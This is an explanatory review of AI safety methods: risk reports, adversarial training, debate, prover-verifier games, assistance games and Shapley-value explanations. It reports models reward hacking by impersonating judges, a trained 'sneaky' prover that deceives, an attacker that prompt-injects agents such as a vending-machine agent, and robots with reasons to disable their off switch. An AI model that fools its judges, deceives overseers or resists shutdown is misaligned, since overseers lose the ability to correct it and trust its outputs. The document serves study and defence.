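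Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict failures at up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The failures included help with making dangerous chemicals and choices that gave the model more power. This is a useful improvement on counting failures, but it assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts, which an attacker's prompts don't. The forecast would also be too low if models behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. The method is better suited to harms that a single bad answer can cause than to harms from a misaligned agent carrying out a long plan.

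### Laws in 2026 and 2027

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

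The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. Providers that follow it explain to the European Commission why each model's remaining risks are acceptable, which is close to making a safety case. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine providers.

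Laws that require a framework let developers decide much of what it contains, so developers have a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. He also objects that version 3 of the policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. The audits in Illinois will be much more useful if auditors examine the evidence for a developer's conclusions as well as whether it followed its own framework. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo examined only whether the company followed its own framework.

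### Level of use and evidence of benefit

If Anthropic's risk reports count as safety cases, then safety cases for frontier models are on the third step of the scale of use, where a method is part of a product or decision. Anthropic's policy requires these reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of outside risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Published safety frameworks are on the fourth step because California requires them, but California, New York and Illinois do not require safety cases by name.

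The evidence of benefit is weak. Preparing for METR's review uncovered one security incident that Anthropic had missed, and the reports have made new facts public. Nobody has shown that a risk report or a review prevented harm or changed the decision to release a model.

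## Adversarial training, debate and assistance games

Game theory has given researchers ways to build safety into training by setting it up as a game, whereas safety cases and risk reports assess a model after training. In adversarial training, a model plays against an attacker. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge. In an assistance game, a machine works for a person but has incomplete information about what that person wants.

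A player in a game is anyone or anything that makes choices, and its payoff is the number it tries to maximize. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a shopkeeper buys one of two locks and a burglar brings one of two tools. With lock A, the shop loses $1,000 to a pick or $9,000 to a drill. With lock B, it loses $4,000 to a pick or $5,000 to a drill. Lock B is the minimax choice because its largest possible loss is smaller. Lock B and the drill are also an equilibrium, since neither person would gain by switching alone.

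### Adversarial training of image classifiers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the defence of an image classifier as a minimax problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and training looks for parameters that keep this worst loss low. Each step of training goes as follows:

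1. Take a batch of labelled images and change each one at random within the limits.
2. Calculate which way to move the pixel values to raise the loss, and move them a small step that way. Pull back any value that has left the limits.
3. Repeat step 2 several times. Mądry and colleagues used seven repetitions for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs.
4. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

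In the toy network from the first section, *w* is 1, *x* is 2 and the right answer is 6, so the error is −4. An attacker who can move *x* by 0.5 lowers *x* to 1.5, which raises the loss from 16 to 20.25. Training then adjusts *w* using this harder input.

With seven attack steps before each update, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. The network also becomes less accurate. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy and adversarial training gave 87.3%. Under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, the adversarially trained network still labelled 45.8% of images correctly. Small networks could not learn the task this way and gave every image the same label. Networks trained against a one-step attack, which takes less computation, did not resist the stronger one.

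In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues beat these scores with about 74% under attacks of the same size. They used much larger networks and a great deal of computer-generated training data.

A low loss would be a guarantee if the attacker always found the worst change, but it only climbs from a random starting point and might miss something worse. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found no unusually bad cases. They conjectured that no attack of this general type would do much better, and compared the idea to cryptography, which also assumes attackers of limited power. The comparison is generous, since cryptographic schemes come with security proofs and this training does not. A better attack can therefore lower the accuracy measured for these models, but not the certified accuracy that a sound verifier calculates.

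### Attack-and-retrain loops for language models

Text has no equivalent of a limit on image changes such as "8 brightness levels", because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Developers instead write rules about what the attacker may alter, and use a second language model as the attacker. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this combination of automated attacks and retraining as common practice in industry.

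*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how OpenAI trained an attacker against a group of defenders that were learning at the same time. In a typical round, the defender works on an ordinary task, such as answering a question from the web, and the attacker may change one thing the defender reads. The attacker scores if the defender does something forbidden, such as leaking simulated private data. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The defender scores if it resists and finishes its task, so it can't win by refusing everything.

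In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. With a varied group of defenders, it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Defenders also became more robust when the attacker kept learning than when it stayed fixed.

Training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI has used this attacker or weaker predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2. When Wallace and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 competition, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded, a lower rate than for any earlier model they tested. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks when entire categories of attack and task had been kept out of training. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, but they wrote these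 before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt to it.

The attacker also succeeded outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that frontier models and the best defences are still vulnerable to attackers that adapt. The minimax formula describes the goal of this training, but it came without a theorem that training would achieve it. A company that needs a firm limit on what a deceived agent can do still needs something like CaMeL, which restricts the agent's actions from outside.

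### Debate and its link to interactive proofs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements about a question. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that decision is the training signal. The hope is that honest answers win because false statements are easier to refute than true ones.

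*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about software. One debater, the programmer, writes a large change to a program, and the other, the reviewer, says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that uses an outside library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version is different, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

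In debate, the opponent chooses which part of a claim to challenge, and each challenge reduces the dispute to a smaller claim. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones, six rounds are enough to get from a claim that depends on a million basic facts to a single fact. The sumcheck protocol also reduces a large claim to a small one, but it uses random challenges.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how much debate could help a judge with limited time. Such a judge can check answers to questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. Debate with optimal play lets the judge settle questions in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games, where a proof may have to cover every possible reply.

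Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What the later theorems assume

The 2018 result assumes that an honest debater can do an exponential amount of computation, which no real system can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many. (For a problem of size 100, that might mean 100², or 10,000, steps against 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits.) But the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which in the software example would mean documenting every piece of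 the code in advance.

Debates that break a claim into parts avoid this work but are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater divides an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

Their solution, prover-estimator debate, gives the debaters different jobs:

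1. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator states how probable each sub-claim is.
3. The prover picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until a human can judge what remains.

An estimator that suspects a flaw but can't find it gives low probabilities. If the prover can't find the flaw either, it can't tell which estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation.

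An honest prover can win only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent sub-claims to be true. Its probability is 90% if each sub-claim has a probability of 99.9%, but 37% if each has a probability of 99%. The protocol may reject an unstable argument like this one even when it is correct, which is safer than accepting an incorrect one. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

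The theorems describe what skilled players would do, and training may not produce such players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate and found that the theory's assumptions did not hold. Even good minimax play may not be enough. In the version of debate that *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses, every strategy for one debater has the same worst case, so minimax gives that debater no reason to argue well.

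*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what else a developer would have to show before relying on an AI system trained through debate to do research: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The theorems are relevant mainly to the second condition.

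### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Later debates did help when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, though part of that gain may come simply from quoting the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and with a judge who answers alone. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat answering alone.

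In their own study, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, with each copy making three statements of up to 100 words. The study collected 507 human judgements, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is a real improvement, but judges chose between two answers, so 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be chance in a sample of that size.

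AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to include padding, jargon, fallacies or a misleading first impression. Among 369 human judges, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical rewrite might have less effect, but training a model to win debates would favour the rewrites that work.

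*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily check both conditions before using debate.

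### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal was about training, and the best evidence on training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If the judge voted for the solution six times, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

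| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The results after the peak matter more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is valuable because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

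The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. That limit could also stop it from explaining a subtle error. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the critic still resorted to capital letters and announcements of "catastrophic" flaws. They can tolerate a dishonest critic because the finished product would use only the solution writer.

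The main open question is whether any of this works on tasks without a definite right answer, the kind debate was designed for. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble detecting plausible but false arguments on such tasks.

### Prover-verifier games

OpenAI tried a related game to make a model's reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept.

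As training progressed, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which the developer has to keep out of use.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports its accuracy on school mathematics as 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The paper proposes to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

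### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a person and a machine have the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to work it out from what the person does. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards, but one that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to allow it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced this idea to one decision. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −20.

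- If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, a human who knows what they want allows the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's choice gives the robot information it lacks.

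### Overconfidence and human error

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and a confident robot might not wait for a human who makes mistakes. The table uses the same payoffs, but with a human who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Let a perfect human decide | Let the error-prone human decide |
|---|---|---|---|
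| 60% | −2.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

At 90%, the robot expects more from acting than from asking the error-prone human, so it has a reason to disable the switch. If the true probability is 60%, acting loses 2 on average, while asking would gain 3.2. The robot is trying to help, but it has the wrong model of what the human wants.

One reply is that robots shouldn't always defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Another reply is that designers should make robots represent their uncertainty accurately. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this by proving that, when the human is not fully rational, the robot will refrain from disabling the switch only if it is uncertain.

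Making the robot very unsure also makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The original game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work in which private information leads even a well-meaning robot to resist being switched off.

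The game shows clearly why a machine might accept correction. But the result depends on the robot having a well-calibrated model of human wishes, and building that model is a large part of the original problem.

### Attempts to scale assistance games

Finding the best action in an assistance game can be extremely hard. *The Oversight Game* notes that one version is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class that debate is supposed to reach. For years, researchers therefore studied tiny examples with at most about ten possible preferences and goals such as collecting lemons.

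*AssistanceZero* (2025) approximated the calculation at a much larger scale, with an assistant that had to infer a player's goal from about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities while helping in a building game similar to Minecraft. The designers of such a test can specify every possible goal in advance, but nobody can do that for the users of a general chatbot. Work on the theory continues, for example in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026).

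### Why adversarial training became routine

Adversarial training succeeded despite needing a lot of computation. It multiplied the computation needed to train image classifiers, and OpenAI calls the training of its attacker the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Debate also needs a lot of computation, since it requires a critic and more training steps, but there is no sign that it needs more than adversarial training does.

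The availability of opponents explains more about which of these methods came into use. In adversarial training for images, a simple calculation generates the attacks. Developers of language models can use their own latest model as the attacker, and they also have real attackers to defend against. Debate has an equally convenient opponent, a second copy of the model, but it also needs a judge that neither copy can fool. An assistance game needs a person, or a realistic simulation of one, whose actions reveal what they want.

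Adversarial training probably differs most from debate and assistance games in how easily developers can measure success. A program can often check whether an agent leaked a password, so the attacker and the defender both get a clear signal, and the developer can see whether the new model is better. Researchers can measure debate reliably only on questions with known answers, and for those a developer could train on the answers directly. In an assistance game, the payoff is what the user really wants, which nobody can observe.

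### Level of use and evidence of benefit

Adversarial training is on the third step of the scale of use, part of a product or decision, because OpenAI uses it on the models it sells. The evidence of benefit is moderate. GPT-5.6 did better than earlier models on tests of whether an attacker can make an agent leak data, and these tests measure something close to the actual harm. But OpenAI tested its own models, and other changes between them may have contributed to the improvement. No published study compares real incidents with and without the training.

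On the published evidence, debate and prover-verifier games are on the first step, and the evidence of benefit is weak for both. Debate has improved some human judgements and kept one training run from going wrong, but only on questions with known answers. Assistance games are also on the first step, and the evidence that they reduce harm is weak because researchers have tested them only in simulations.

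## Shapley values as explanations of model decisions

Lenders, insurers and hospitals use models that score people from a table of facts, such as income or blood pressure. One popular way to explain a score is to divide the credit for it among those facts, using a rule from game theory. Unlike adversarial training or debate, this method applies to a model that has already been trained.

### Shapley's rule

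Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share a joint gain among the people who produced it. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a central concept in the theory of cooperation, with uses in economics and politics.

Suppose A alone earns 10, B alone earns 20, and the two together earn 50. If A starts and B joins, A adds 10 and B adds 40. If B starts and A joins, B adds 20 and A adds 30. Shapley's rule averages what each adds over the possible orders, so A gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 and B gets (40 + 20) / 2 = 30.

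For n players, the credit of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is what the group earns by itself. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, for example, i comes first in two of the six orders, so when S is empty the share is 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S.

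Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal credit.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's credit for two games together is the sum of the credits for each.

### From players to features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version of Shapley values for machine learning. The players are the model's inputs (features), and the gain is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. If a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and a particular applicant's at 25%, SHAP divides the extra 15 percentage points among the features. It might assign +12 to missed payments, +5 to a short credit history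 and −2 to a good income.

Lundberg and Lee proved that several earlier explanation methods had the same additive form, and that only Shapley values satisfy three properties adapted from the axioms. In their user studies, SHAP matched people's explanations of simple models better than rival methods did. This match is evidence that the credits look reasonable, but not that they help people make decisions.

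### Leaving a feature out

To apply the formula, a developer needs to know what the model would predict without some of its features. But most models can't run with missing inputs, so the developer has to substitute other values for them.

Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to anyone with a high income and 0 to everyone else. It also receives data on home ownership but ignores it. Half the population has a high income, and the same half owns homes. The table shows the credits for an applicant who has both.

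| How to fill the gap | Credit for income | Credit for home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Values from random people | 0.5 | 0 |
| Values from people who match the applicant's known features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A fixed reference person with a low income and no home | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, home ownership gets half the credit because knowing that someone owns a home reveals their income. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that only the method in the first row guarantees zero credit for an unused feature. If the model instead used postcode and ignored race, an auditor using the second method might notice discrimination by proxy, while the first method would correctly show that the model does not use race.

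Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP by the second method. They later favoured the first, which the most common software uses, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). The first method also has a weakness, because it combines features from different people and can therefore run the model on impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

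### Making it fast

A model with 30 features has more than a billion possible groups of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as is verifying neural networks. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP tests only a sample of the groups and uses a weighted regression to estimate all the credits at once.

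TreeSHAP, a later algorithm, avoids sampling for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending and fraud detection. A decision tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether income is above $40,000, and ends at a "leaf" that holds a number. When a test uses a left-out feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Each leaf depends only on the few features along its path, so its credits are quick to calculate. The additivity axiom allows the algorithm to add up the credits from all the leaves and trees. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and six tests per path, this takes on the order of 230,000 steps, while going through every possible group drawn from 30 features would take trillions.

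### Who uses it

ClickHouse's *shap*, a page of download statistics, showed 7.5 million downloads of the free SHAP software in a month and 301 million in total. An unknown share of these came from automated systems that reinstall the same package. The software is still maintained, and CERN's *shap 0.51.0* (2026) lists a release in March 2026. According to Ecosyste.ms, MLflow, a popular platform for managing models, depends on it.

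US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's archived page *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* states that lenders must not use technology if they can't give accurate reasons for its decisions. This created a market for explanations, in which Zest AI sells lenders a Shapley-based method for finding the reasons. An opinion piece from the company in American Banker describes a trial with three banks at an event the regulator organised.

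Financial regulators tolerate Shapley values more than they endorse them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises guidance from an international association of insurance supervisors. The guidance suggests that insurers could make the use of complex AI conditional on tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", while recognising the tools' limits. LIME is an older method that fits a simple model to the predictions around one case. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), written with large US banks, treats the choice of tool as a risk management question for lenders.

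Medical researchers use the method too, for intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and the design of clinical trials.

### Hiding bias from an explanation

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit SHAP's unrealistic combinations. They built models that decided purely by race or gender, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They then added a detector trained to recognise SHAP's artificial cases, so that the combined model discriminated when a case looked real and followed a harmless rule when it looked artificial.

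With one harmless feature as a decoy, the attack removed race or gender from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of the defendants, all the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. With two decoys, it succeeded for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. The attack was less effective against SHAP than against LIME because SHAP's credits must add up to the prediction, which spreads them over more features.

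The deception against SHAP was also imperfect because the detector mistook some real cases for artificial ones, so the combined model agreed with the openly biased one on only 75% to 91% of real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. More simply, an auditor with records of real decisions would expose a model this biased by comparing outcomes by race, without using SHAP or any other explanation method. The attack study is a strong reason not to accept SHAP charts as proof of fairness from a company with something to hide, but it provides little evidence about honest users.

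### The impossibility theorems

Honest users can also draw the wrong conclusion from the credits about how a model would respond to a small change in one feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with SHAP and with every other method that treats each feature separately when the model does and whose credits add up to the difference from the average.

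A feature can have the same Shapley value in two models that respond in opposite ways when the feature changes. Suppose two lending models use only income, both give an applicant a score of 0.7, and both have an average score of 0.5. SHAP therefore assigns income +0.2 in both cases. But in one model the score rises steadily with income, while in the other it peaks just below the applicant's income and then falls, so a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

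Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any behaviour a user might want to tell apart, provided the family of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are. In the worst case, the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present is no higher than the chance of a false alarm, which is no better than guessing. The theorem does not apply to a family of purely linear models, where SHAP gives the right answer.

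SHAP might work better on real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether SHAP could show which direction to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiments did not include tree models, which many businesses use SHAP to explain.

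Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs, a practical number for a small model, would detect over 90% of cases in which the model is sensitive to a feature, with no false alarms.

Feature rankings have a further problem when two features carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models may rely on either one, so retraining can reverse their order in the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across such models and complete.

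### A decisive feature with no credit

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva object to the way SHAP measures what a group of features is worth. One of their examples has two features that can each be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second.

When both features are 1, the first alone fixes the output, but SHAP gives it a credit of zero and gives 0.25 to the second, which makes no difference here. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output from its average of 0.75 to 1. Learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

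Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but assign a group of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the first feature then gets all the credit. They built a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates these corrected values. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases.

They compared the two tools' rankings on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and reported "essentially no correlation". Their figures don't fully support that claim. The average overlap was 0.05 or less on two datasets, but 0.70 and 0.84 on two small ones. The comparison also doesn't show which ranking is more useful to people.

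Defenders mostly point to results. Létoffé and colleagues quote a passage saying that SHAP has contributed to discoveries in leading journals and that researchers had cited the 2017 paper more than 34,000 times by May 2025. As Létoffé and colleagues reply, popularity doesn't establish rigour. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) says the company has empirically validated the accuracy of its key factors, but Zest AI sells the method.

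A better defence is that SHAP correctly measures a different quantity, which is how much each feature moves the expected prediction, averaged over the orders in which features are added. A zero can be the correct value of that quantity, but users read it as "this feature had no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this conclusion about eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero.

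### Do the explanations improve decisions?

The most direct test comes from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. In each review, the person saw either one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation.

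No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Three versions raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. People may have become more confident in their decisions without making better ones, which could make them slower to question a faulty model.

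The margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, and the experiment could not show whether analysts learn to use the charts over months. The versions that scored best on standard technical measures were not the ones people found clearest, so a developer can't choose a good explanation for users from those measures alone.

### Language models and frontier laboratories

No frontier developer is publicly known to rely on Shapley values for safety work on its language models. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups of tokens, and deleting a word such as "not" changes the meaning of the others. Even exact Shapley values for the words in a prompt would not reveal whether a model was planning to deceive its user.

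Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have instead published research on the inside of the network. Sparse autoencoders break its internal activity into patterns that people can often name, and probes are small classifiers that test for a particular pattern, such as one linked to deception. Researchers also change an internal value and see how the output changes, which is closer to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Like SHAP's users, they still have to choose a replacement for the value they remove. Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering.

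### What the axioms guarantee

The axioms guarantee a consistent division of credit once someone has chosen how to value each group of features. They don't determine that choice, which changed the credit for income from 0.25 to 1 in the home-ownership example. They also don't show what would happen if a feature changed.

Efficiency is a natural requirement for partners dividing money, because they have to hand out exactly what they earned. A rejected loan applicant isn't dividing a total and usually wants to know what to change to get the loan. A doctor may want to know whether a model is reacting to a watermark on an X-ray. Rerunning the model with a different income, or without the watermark, answers these questions more directly than Shapley values do. Shapley values suit someone who wants to know which features moved a score away from the average, which is fairly close to what a lender's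 list of reasons provides.

### Level of use and evidence of benefit

Shapley values reach the third step of the scale of use (part of a product or decision) because companies sell them to lenders as a way to explain why applicants were rejected. They do not reach the fourth step because the insurance guidance mentions them only as an option.

The evidence of benefit is weak. In the fraud-review study, confidence rose but accuracy did not reliably improve. Developers may well use SHAP to find faults in their own models, but none of the studies covered here measures how often that prevents harm.
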